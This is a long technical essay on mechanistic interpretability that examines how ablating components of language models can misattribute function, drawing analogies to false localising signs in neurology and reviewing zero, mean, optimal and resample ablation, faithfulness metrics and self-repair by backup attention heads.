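A false localising sign and a misleading ablation can come from the same chain of events. Disease or ablation at A disturbs an intact part, B, which then stops doing its job. A neurologist who sees B fail may wrongly look for the disease at B, while an experimenter who ablated A may wrongly conclude that A normally does B's job.

The neurologist knows what each nerve and tract does and infers where the damage is, while the experimenter knows where the damage is and infers what the damaged part does. Both go wrong by assuming that the damage and the lost function are in the same place.

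The woman with the tumour in her lower back could have misled either a neurologist or an experimenter. Her eyes could not turn outward, so the neurologist would first suspect the sixth nerves. The experimenter would know that the tumour had stopped this movement and that removing the tumour had restored it, and might infer that the lower back moves the eyes. Nobody would believe this, because anatomists have traced the nerves that do. Interpretability researchers seldom have a comparable map of a network, so an equally wrong conclusion about an attention head may look reasonable.

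Reasoning from symptom to damage is also unreliable when a function depends on many regions, because its loss shows only that at least one of them has failed. It usually takes a scan to find out which. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* illustrates this with Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe. Once researchers knew that damage there made speech difficult to produce, some wrongly assumed that anyone with the same difficulty must have damage there.

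Denoising, in which an experimenter patches a failing run to find what repairs it, is closer to the neurologist's task than ablation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a sufficient component as one that produces the behaviour when active alone. Denoising is an easier test of sufficiency than this definition implies, because every other component is still running. Bair and colleagues ran a test closer to the definition when they kept a task's attention heads and removed most of the others, and their model did badly.

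A successful patch can also lead an experimenter to repeat the neurologist's mistake. If doctors could make a sixth nerve conduct again without touching the tumour, the eye would move, but the disease would still be elsewhere. Similarly, restoring an activation at any point between a network's fault and its output may bring the behaviour back.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

Whether an experimenter has mislocated a behaviour depends on what it means for a component to be responsible for it. It may mean that the behaviour fails without the component. It may mean that the component carries information about the current input that the network normally uses for the behaviour. Or it may mean that the component holds the weights that changed when the network learned the behaviour.

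*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns against confusing causal relevance with causal role. An ablation can show that a component is relevant, since changing it changes the behaviour, but several accounts of what the component does may predict the same change. In one of the paper's examples, suddenly silencing a region of a songbird's brain spoils its song, but the song survives when the region is destroyed.

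Finding information in a component doesn't show that the network uses it. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Language models can also encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

Ablation experiments rarely address where in the network a behaviour was learned. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, come close because they used two kinds of lesion. One set a unit's output to zero, and the other overwrote its weights with random numbers to erase what it had learned. But harm from overwriting shows only that the finished model needs weights similar to its current ones, which may have had much the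 same values before the model learned the behaviour. An experimenter would have to compare the network before and after learning to find out.

### A network with two components

A very small network shows how these meanings can conflict. The input x is +1 or −1, equally often, and the task is to report its sign. Component A ignores the input and always outputs 2. Component B outputs A + x or 0, whichever is larger. The network's answer is the sign of B − 2.

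| Intervention | B when x = +1 | B when x = −1 | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | +1, −1 | 100% |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | −1, −1 | 50% |
| Set A to its mean, 2 | 3 | 1 | +1, −1 | 100% |
| Set A to 5 | 6 | 4 | +1, +1 | 50% |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 0 | −1, −1 | 50% |
| Set B to its mean, 2 | 2 | 2 | none (B − 2 = 0) | 50% if it guesses |

Zeroing A does as much harm as zeroing B, although A's output contains no information about x. The harm from zeroing A comes entirely from the value zero. B still gives different outputs for the two inputs, 1 and 0, but both are now below 2, so the network always answers −1. Replacing A's output with any constant between 1 and 3 would have kept accuracy at 100%. Mean ablation therefore does nothing to A, while mean-ablating B leaves the network unable to distinguish the inputs.

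Someone who zeroes A and calls it responsible is right if "responsible" means that the behaviour fails when A outputs zero, but wrong if it means that A carries the information about x, because only B does.

An experimenter cannot tell from the finished network which component holds the weights that changed as the network learned the task. Suppose A's output was 0 at the start of training, everything else was as above, and training changed only A's constant. The network would have begun at 50% accuracy, and A would hold the one weight that changed. Suppose instead that A's output was 2 from the start, and training changed only the weight that B gives to x, from 0 to 1. Then B would hold the one weight that changed. Both histories produce the same network, so every ablation gives the same result for both.

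A resembles what neuroscientists call a permissive region. Quintana and colleagues explain that such a region may supply only a steady level of excitation or inhibition, which sets how sensitive another region is. In the finches, the region that had lost its input readjusted within days. A similar adjustment would restore the small network's accuracy to 100% with A still at zero, if the final threshold dropped from 2 to 0.5. But a network with fixed weights cannot make this adjustment, so an experimenter who waits for recovery will never discover that A was only permissive.

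Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the problem more generally. They use "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available interventions cannot tell apart. If the only experiment is to zero A and measure accuracy, "A detects the sign of x" and "A supplies a constant that B needs" belong to the same class. Joshi and colleagues therefore say that ablating a circuit measures the effect of the chosen ablation but is "not yet a unique localisation".

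A second intervention can separate the two hypotheses. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component supposedly performs, then working out what else should change if that is right. If A detected the sign of x, its output would differ between the two inputs, and patching it from one run into the other would change the answer, but neither happens. Real components are rarely this clear-cut, because one head may supply both a steady output and some information about the input, and zeroing it removes both.

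### Where the comparison with neurology fails

A tumour can disable a nerve that it has no connection with, because both are in the same closed space. A network has no fluid, blood vessels or rigid skull, so an ablation can affect only components that receive the altered signal, directly or through other components. In a transformer, these components are in later layers, at the same token or later ones. However, every layer then processes any text the damaged model writes. The closest equivalent to pressure is probably the normalisation step, because removing one large addition to the residual stream changes the relative size of all the others.

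B also fails in a different way from the woman's sixth nerves. The nerves had stopped working, whereas B in the small network still computes max(0, A + x), but its output has become useless to the next step.

Experimenters have much more control over a network than over a brain. Geiger and colleagues point out that experimenters can measure and manipulate a network's variables "with perfect precision and accuracy". They can repeat a lesion, vary its strength, and undo it without causing lasting damage or giving the network time to relearn. They can also choose which components to damage together, while researchers who study strokes have to accept the combinations of damaged areas that the arteries produce.

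Most of these advantages don't protect against mislocation. Mah and colleagues warn that repeating a stroke study also repeats its errors of location, so agreement between research groups doesn't show that the location is right. Zeroing A likewise gives 50% accuracy every time. Varying the strength of the lesion doesn't help either. As A's output falls from 2 to 0, the value of B − 2 for x = +1 falls steadily from 1 to −1, so the harm grows with the strength of the lesion even though A carries no information. Undoing the lesion to A restores full accuracy, but so would undoing a lesion to B.

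The experimenter's more useful advantage is being able to choose the replacement value. In one extra run, the experimenter can hold A at its average activity while removing its response to the current input, which a surgeon cannot do with a brain region. The result shows that A does not carry the information.

### Lesions as a standard of evidence

Mah and colleagues criticise the usual way of mapping lesions, but they still hold that only a deficit after disruption can establish that a function requires a brain region. Several papers from 2026 apply this reasoning to language models, though they differ on how far it applies.

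Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, call mapping human lesions to symptoms the "gold standard" for linking brain and behaviour. They argue that ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to what a model needs for language, because models can keep their scores on a broad test of knowledge after losing 40% of their layers. They therefore compared a damaged model with people who had aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage.

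The researchers used data from stroke patients, 214 for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion, to build formulas that predict damage in 24 brain regions from the kinds of errors a person makes. They then added random noise to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model, one layer at a time, gave it the same tests, and put its errors into the formulas to get a predicted brain lesion for each damaged version. Finally, they found the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's and compared the prediction with those patients' lesions and with the lesions of five random patients. The similar patients' lesions were closer to the prediction in 67.1% of the naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence-completion conditions, but the average gain in correlation was only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

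This seems weak support for using human lesions to validate claims about a model. The model contributes only a set of error rates. Both the predicted lesion and the lesions used for comparison come from patients, so an invented set of error rates within the human range might have passed the test too. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge a related concern, that the split they found between errors of meaning and errors of sound may come from the patients' data. The comparison also doesn't test which layer of the model does what. They suggest doing that next, by checking whether patients with different deficits match damage to different layers. (Fridriksson and one co-author have ownership interests in companies that hold patents on the technology.)

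Wang and colleagues trained two models further on speech from people with Broca's aphasia, which is halting and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, which is fluent but often makes little sense. They ranked the models' units by their contribution to this training and damaged up to the top 2%. Scores on a text version of a clinical aphasia test fell as the damage increased, and fell further than after random damage of the same size.

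These results are good evidence that the chosen units matter, but A would pass both tests. Removing more of A does more harm, and if the small network also had a hundred idle components, zeroing A would do far more harm than zeroing a component at random. There is also some evidence against a specific role for the units. In one of the two models, a standard transformer, lesions aimed at the two kinds of aphasia ended up producing similarly low scores.

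Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, have stronger evidence, largely because of how they chose their neurons. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language and in formal, social and physical reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of inputs that differed slightly and had different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference between its activations on the two inputs by an estimate of how strongly its activation affects the answer. A component with a constant output always scores zero, so this method would never select A. B would score well, because its output changes by 2.

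Han and colleagues then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the other input of each pair, and tested the model on the remaining tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and 2.5% on tasks from other domains. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results. The language neurons were the most selective. Replacing their activations lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% elsewhere.

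Shared vocabulary could explain part of this pattern, since tasks about physical reasoning all mention objects and materials. To check, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which can represent such words but cannot do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so vocabulary alone is an unlikely explanation, although GPT-2 is also much smaller and older than the other models.

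The experiment supports the claim that these neurons carry information that tasks in one domain use. It gives weaker support to Han and colleagues' conclusion that each domain has its own module. The top neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by an average of only 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Ablating the neurons for social reasoning lowered accuracy on other social tasks by only 7.9%. Caution is also warranted because even double dissociations assigned functions to the wrong structures in Young and colleagues' simulation. The results also don't show whether the neurons compute the information or pass it on.

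Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, are more cautious about what lesions can show. They lesioned five models of about a billion parameters each, every time zeroing between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer. They then used another language model to check for symptoms of aphasia in the damaged models' answers and in 6,000 samples of human language, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia. The models showed the full range of symptoms, but in very different proportions from the human samples. They got stuck in repetition in 43.4% of outputs, compared with 10.9% of the human samples, and their meaning was unclear in 14.4%, compared with 45.2%.

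The symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller set that speech-language pathologists had labelled, 50 of 306 human samples fitted the pattern of a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model outputs did. Roll and colleagues found, as Wang and colleagues had, that the effects of some lesions resembled one type of human aphasia more than another, but they consider this resemblance small compared with the differences. Some of the excess repetition may have arisen because they always took the model's most likely next token, which can encourage loops.

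Roll and colleagues call a lesion profile a "controlled stress test" of the model rather than a record of what a component normally does, because damage can create internal states that never occurred in training. They got similar results when they replaced weights with their averages instead of zero. This is a weaker check than mean ablation because average weights don't produce a component's average output, so the later layers may still have received unfamiliar values. Unfamiliar states are less of a concern in Han and colleagues' main experiment because each replacement value was one that the neuron produces on an ordinary input, although the combination of values may still have been unusual.

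The two experiments also found the largest effects at different depths. Roll and colleagues found that lesions in early layers did the most harm and that lesions beyond about 70% of the way through a model had almost no effect. In Han and colleagues' models, the neurons that mattered for reasoning were mostly in the middle and later layers. The models and tasks were different, so the results may not conflict. But we would also expect this difference if early layers supply what all later processing needs, as A does for B. Zeroing weights removes that support, whereas swapping activations between two nearly identical inputs mostly leaves it in place.

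## Replacement values that disturb intact parts of the network

When an experimenter zeroes a component, the rest of the network loses the information that component carried. Later components also receive an input unlike any they had in training, and may fail for that reason alone. The harm from the lost information is the deletion effect, and the harm from the strange input is the disturbance effect. Measuring only the final behaviour shows the two combined. If most of the harm is disturbance, the ablation is somewhat like the frontal tumour, which stopped an eye muscle from working even though the front of the brain does not directly control it.

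### How a missing constant upsets later layers

Suppose the residual stream at one token holds just two numbers. The first is 100, which one component adds on every input, and the second is 1, which carries information about the text. The normalisation step divides both by the length of the vector, about 100, so the next block receives roughly 1 and 0.01. If an experimenter zeroes the constant component, the length falls to 1 and the block receives 0 and 1. The block now receives the second number at a hundred times its usual size, although that number has not changed in the stream.

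The effects then spread to components whose learned weights are unchanged. In the next layer, the altered input changes which tokens the attention heads match, so a head may copy from the wrong place. MLP neurons that are usually inactive may become active. These heads and neurons add their outputs to the residual stream, so later layers receive their errors as well as the original gap.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found activations in real models much like the 100 in this example. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations plotted for a short text were this extreme. These activations occurred in the same two positions of the vector, at the first token and the first full stop or line break, and their values hardly depended on the text.

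Sun and colleagues set these few massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.47 to infinity on a set of Wikipedia articles, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they replaced the activations with their average values instead, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. Since the averages carry no information about the current text, almost the whole collapse was a disturbance effect. It probably involved attention, because in later layers most attention goes to the tokens with massive activations.

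Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* and found that not every model reacts this way. Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity on the Wikipedia articles from 7.26 to about 18,441 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 8.05 to about 102 in Gemma-2-2B, but left it at 10.99 in OPT-6.7B. Replacing the activations with their averages made almost no difference in any of these models. The researchers looked for a property that would predict which models collapse, but found only a weak pattern in how the activations grow and shrink from layer to layer. An experimenter therefore has to test for the disturbance in each model.

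### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson call this disturbance "spoofing" and describe two ways it can arise. The replacement value may make the network process the current input as if it were a different one. Or it may conflict with what the intact components supply, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

A classifier with two possible inputs, each with its own label, illustrates the difference between deletion and spoofing. One component carries all the information about which input has arrived. Deletion and spoofing both remove that information, but they produce different losses relative to the intact classifier's certain answer. With deletion, the sensible output would be 50% for each label, and the loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. With spoofing, an experimenter inserts the component's output from the other input, so the classifier gives the wrong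 label a probability of 100% and the loss is infinite.

The component often produces the value inserted in this example, so keeping to natural values does not prevent spoofing. An unnatural value is also not always harmful. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that a change does not affect the next layer's output if that layer's weights cancel it exactly.

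Natural values can also form unnatural combinations. Grant and colleagues imagine two activations whose natural pairs of values fill a disc. If the disc has a radius of 1 and is centred on zero, the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Patching the first activation from the (1, 0) run into the (0, 1) run gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Li and Janson argue that nearly any change to an internal component creates an unnatural combination, because a neuron's value can usually be worked out from its neighbours' values. In their view, the response of later layers is what matters. This seems right, though that response is harder for the experimenter to assess than whether a value looks normal.

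In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama similarly divide the harm into lost information and added "noise". They expect the noise to grow as the replacement gets further from the neuron's usual value, which suggests looking for the value that does the least harm.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson look for that value directly. They define loss as the distance between the ablated model's output and the intact model's output on the same input. The intact model then has a loss of zero, so the gap Δ is simply the ablated model's expected loss. If the component is held at a constant *a* for every input X, the expected loss is

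g(*a*) = E[ L( M(X, *a*), M(X) ) ]

where M(X, *a*) is the model's output with the component held at *a*, and L is the distance from the intact output M(X). Optimal ablation uses the constant *a*\* that makes g as small as possible. Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean.

No method whose replacement ignores the input can have a smaller gap, and the proof is short. Such a method may always use the same value, as zero and mean ablation do, or draw a value R at random, as resample ablation does. Because R is independent of the input, the expected loss when R happens to equal *a* is g(*a*). The method's overall gap is the average of g over the values it might draw. Each of those losses is at least g(*a*\*), so their average is too:

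Δ = E[ g(R) ] ≥ g(*a*\*) = Δ_opt

Like zero and the mean, the optimal constant carries no information about the current input. If zero or mean ablation produces a larger gap than Δ_opt, the excess must therefore come from disturbance. This excess may not include all the disturbance, because Δ_opt may contain some too. A component that normally sends strong, exact signals may have no constant replacement that leaves later layers undisturbed.

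Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification, a task that interpretability researchers have studied heavily in GPT-2 small. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". Li and Janson ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn. They also used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with the output it produces when the names in the sentence are changed. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this kind of replacement partly because it tends to keep activations closer to the natural distribution.

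| Method | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, disturbance to intact parts of the network accounted for at least 88.9% of the harm from zero ablation and at least 67% of the harm from mean ablation. This is strong evidence that, on this task, the size of an ablation effect is a poor measure of how much information a component carries.

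The median ratio is weaker evidence of mislocation. A method that made every effect nine times too large would still rank the components correctly. The median also describes a typical component, and most components matter little for a narrow task. The ratios could be quite different for the few components with large effects, which are the ones researchers would name as responsible.

The rank correlations are more relevant because they compare the order of the components. Zero ablation's correlation of 0.590 with counterfactual ablation means that the two often rank components differently. But counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard because, like any patch between similar prompts, it misses components that behave the same on both, such as one that signals that the next word should be a name. An optimal constant can also supply that signal, so optimal and counterfactual ablation may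 agree partly because both overlook such components, whereas zero ablation removes their contribution.

Li and Janson's work on factual recall bears more directly on location. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts about facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and corrupted the name of the subject. They restored the original outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. With random noise, which earlier researchers had used to corrupt the subject, the best group of layers restored 20.2%, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 restored an average of 7.0%. With an optimal constant in place of the subject, layers 30 to 34 restored 42.6%, while the groups centred on layers 15 to 23 averaged only 1.7%.

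The optimal constant thus gave a much sharper map, and noise may have made some unimportant layers look mildly useful. Disturbance may not be the only reason, because the noise probably also failed to remove some of the information about the subject. The right answer still had a probability of 12.3% with noise, compared with 8.7% with the constant.

### A feature that head 3 seemed to drive

An experiment from May 2026 shows how the choice between zero and the mean as a replacement value can determine which component is identified as responsible. An independent researcher studied layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. One of the 16,384 features responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To find which attention head in layer 12 drove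 this feature, the researcher ablated the heads one at a time on 2,000 sequences in which a token appeared twice.

Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%. The next largest drops among the reported heads were 19% for head 0 and 12% for head 6. The researcher had half drafted an account of head 3 as the feature's source before trying mean ablation. Mean-ablating head 3 instead raised the activation by 7%. The largest change from mean-ablating any head in the layer was a rise of about 14%, from head 2, which had shown almost no effect when zeroed.

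Suppose the feature's normal activation is 100. Replacing head 3's output with its average removes everything that varies between sequences and raises the activation to 107. Replacing the output with zero removes the average as well, and the activation falls to 43. The whole fall comes from removing the average, so it is no evidence that head 3 supplies the feature with information about a particular sequence.

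Head 3 may still be relevant to repetition. The researcher computed the average over the same sequences, which all contained a repetition, so if head 3 signals that a token has appeared before, the average may have kept part of that signal. An average over ordinary text, or a patch from similar sequences without a repetition, would be a better test. The feature may also depend on head 3's steady output, much as component B depended on a constant from A in the small network above. The experiment covered only one layer of one model, and the effect sizes came from a single run.

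Head 6 had the largest effect on the model's accuracy at the copying task. Ablating it with either method cut a different feature, which responded to parallel or repeated phrasing, by about 30%. The claim that head 6 contributes to that feature is therefore much safer than the claim about head 3.

### Faithfulness scores

Researchers also use ablation to test circuits. A circuit is a set of components, and sometimes the connections between them, that supposedly carries out a task. The usual test ablates everything *outside* the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour survives:

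faithfulness = 100% × (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference of the whole model)

A score of 100% means that the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the whole model does. A negative score means that it favours the wrong one. The score can exceed 100% because some of the ablated components may normally work against the right answer.

Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and reported a faithfulness of 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with small changes to the method. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Scores also fell when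 they ablated the components outside the circuit without regard to the token positions that the circuit specifies. Some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

The score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose the whole model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average difference by the model's gives 80%, while calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 125%. Averaging percentages also gave much higher scores on the real circuit. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can look good even if the circuit doesn't match the model on many prompts.

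Different ablations can also imply different circuits. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program instead of training. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only each token's position, which doesn't depend on the text. Resample ablation preserves this information, so the connection appears unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys it and the connection becomes essential. Earlier work had found that three automatic circuit-finding methods, which relied on resampling, missed parts of the zero-ablation circuit. All three matched the resample-ablation circuit perfectly.

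Miller and colleagues conclude that a task is not fully defined until someone specifies the ablation. For indirect object identification, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever determines that the next word is a name, and mean ablation if it should not. Their main point is convincing, but their advice seems too favourable to zero ablation. Zeroing removes what is constant across prompts, but it can also cause a collapse unrelated to choosing a name, as the massive activations show.

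*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives an example of a misleading score. A Llama model with about 3 billion parameters retained 69.9% of its accuracy when the experimenters kept only heads that their method had rated as nearly irrelevant and zeroed the other candidates. Zeroing those heads instead lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper suggests that the model has redundant heads, or that zeroing the other candidates removed some that had been interfering.

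Li and Janson think disturbance makes good circuits look bad. They searched for the best circuits with about as many connections as the ones researchers had mapped by hand. For indirect object identification, the best one had an optimal-ablation gap only 29% below that of the hand-mapped circuit. With the other methods, even circuits smaller than the hand-mapped one had gaps 84% to 85% below its gap. If the hand-mapped circuit is roughly right, optimal ablation is the better way to judge circuits. But this conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, and researchers had built the circuit partly from ablation and patching experiments.

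### When zero and mean ablation agree

The choice of value often makes little difference. When Bair and colleagues also removed their top five mathematics heads with mean ablation, the score on school mathematics problems fell by 36.3 points, compared with about 41 under zero ablation. General benchmark scores again fell by only 1. Losing the heads' average outputs therefore explains little of the harm. *Beyond Importance* (2026) likewise found that the first MLP block had the largest effect on factual recall in GPT-2 small, whether the experimenters replaced its output with zero, its average or its output from another prompt.

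*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that zero and mean ablation agree. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and measured how much removing each task's circuit lowered accuracy on every task. The drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits made of single neurons. One of the paper's main findings, that circuits are not very specific to their tasks, is also not just a result of using zero. With one way of selecting heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit under zero ablation, and by 1.6 points more under mean ablation.

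However, each of their 180 data points is a pair of tasks in one model rather than a single component. The correlation shows that the two methods agree about how harmful it is to remove a whole circuit, but they could still disagree about which head within it matters most. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ranking the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one was a poor way to find known backup heads, which take over when others fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with mean ablation.

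We should expect the two methods to differ most when a component's average activation is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) seems to confirm this. In five model families with average activations very close to zero, the harm from one method correlated with the harm from the other at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where averages are often well away from zero.

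But the experimenters replaced every unit with the same number, the average over all units in all layers. Where that number is nearly zero, their mean ablation is almost identical to zero ablation, so the two were bound to give similar results. In GPT-2, the shared average may have been an unnatural value for many individual units. The result is therefore not good evidence about replacing each unit with its own mean, though it is a useful warning that "mean ablation" can refer to different procedures.

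### Unnatural means and constants that help too much

A unit's own mean can be unnatural too. Pochinkov and colleagues found attention neurons in RoBERTa, an older language model, whose activations cluster around two values. If a neuron is usually near −5 or 5, its mean can be 0, which it almost never outputs. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that in image-recognition networks, replacing units with their means did significantly more damage than replacing them with zero. One likely reason is that many units in such networks output zero when the pattern they detect is absent, so the rest of the network often receives zeros from them but rarely a constant weak signal.

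Pochinkov and colleagues tried setting each ablated neuron to its most common value. After they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, the model predicted 51.3% of tokens correctly with this method, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros, compared with 60.1% when intact. But when they ablated 90% of the neurons in RoBERTa, zeros did best, at 11.2%, and the most common value gave only 6.4%. Resampling, which uses values from an unrelated input, usually did the most harm, perhaps because those values favour the wrong predictions.

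Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the output depends linearly on the component and the loss is the squared error. Transformers are far from linear, so we cannot generally assume that the mean is neutral.

Optimal ablation avoids this problem but can hide a real dependence. Suppose nine out of ten prompts in a test set have the answer "Rome". A constant that makes "Rome" more likely on every prompt would give a small gap, even if the component normally computes the city, because the constant reflects the most common answer in the test set. More varied prompts would reduce this problem, but they would not help with a component that supplies the same thing on every input, because the best constant will supply it too. Optimal ablation gives such a component a gap of zero, even if the behaviour fails without it.

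The search for a constant may also find one that activates a mechanism the model does not normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think a model is unlikely to have many spare mechanisms for a complex task, because they would waste capacity. This is only partly reassuring, since GPT-2 small has backup heads even for a task as simple as choosing a name.

Training the network with dropout, which regularly sets random components to zero, could remove much of the disturbance. Later layers would learn to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing, so zero ablation would mainly measure the effect of deleting the component. But Li and Janson point out that dropout changes the network under study and encourages several components to do the same job, which makes it harder to locate any behaviour.

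## Backup components that hide the one normally responsible

Disturbance makes a component look more important than it is, but an experimenter can also underestimate a component. Ablating the one that normally does a job may have little effect because later components change what they contribute and preserve part of the behaviour, which is called self-repair. Similarly, in monkeys, one eye-movement region can compensate for the loss of another.

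Suppose that component P writes the input x to the residual stream, that a later component Q writes 0.7 × (x − P's output), and that the network's answer is the sum of their outputs. In the intact network, P writes all of x, so Q writes 0. If x is 1, zeroing P makes Q write 0.7, so the answer falls by only 0.3. Zeroing Q alone doesn't change the answer, but zeroing both lowers it by 1, more than three times the combined effect of zeroing each separately.

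An experimenter who ablated one component at a time might conclude that P contributes less than a third of the answer, although P supplies all of it in the intact network. P is only partly responsible if "responsible" means that the behaviour fails without the component, but fully responsible if it means that the component carries the information the network normally uses.

Q is even harder to find because, in the intact network, it looks exactly like a component that never does anything. Both output zero, and removing either changes nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can match on every such measurement and still differ once the main component is removed.

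### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first known example in a language model came from indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small predicts "John" in the sentence about Mary giving away an apple. Three attention heads, called name movers, attend to "John" and raise its logit.

To check that they had not missed any similar heads, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers with mean ablation. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the right name, and they labelled the eight with the most direct influence "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the name of the person giving the apple, which is the wrong answer.

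*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the change in more detail. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the experimenters removed the name movers and also held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups' response preserved part of the behaviour. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

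Researchers can easily leave backups out of a circuit, because a faithfulness score does not measure what happens when part of the circuit fails. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit without the backups or the heads that lower the right answer's logit. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while their full circuit of 26 heads was off by 0.46.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that training with dropout had produced the backups. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

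The experimenters gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's preferred token, with every other component held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the experimenters ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt components that depend on it.

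In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 raise the preferred token's logit more than before. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less after the ablation. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, the two responses together compensated for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

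### Single heads and the normalisation step

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models that included GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. They defined

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

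Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it more than made up for the lost effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. They thought one mechanism was unlikely to explain all this, and they identified two that explain part of it.

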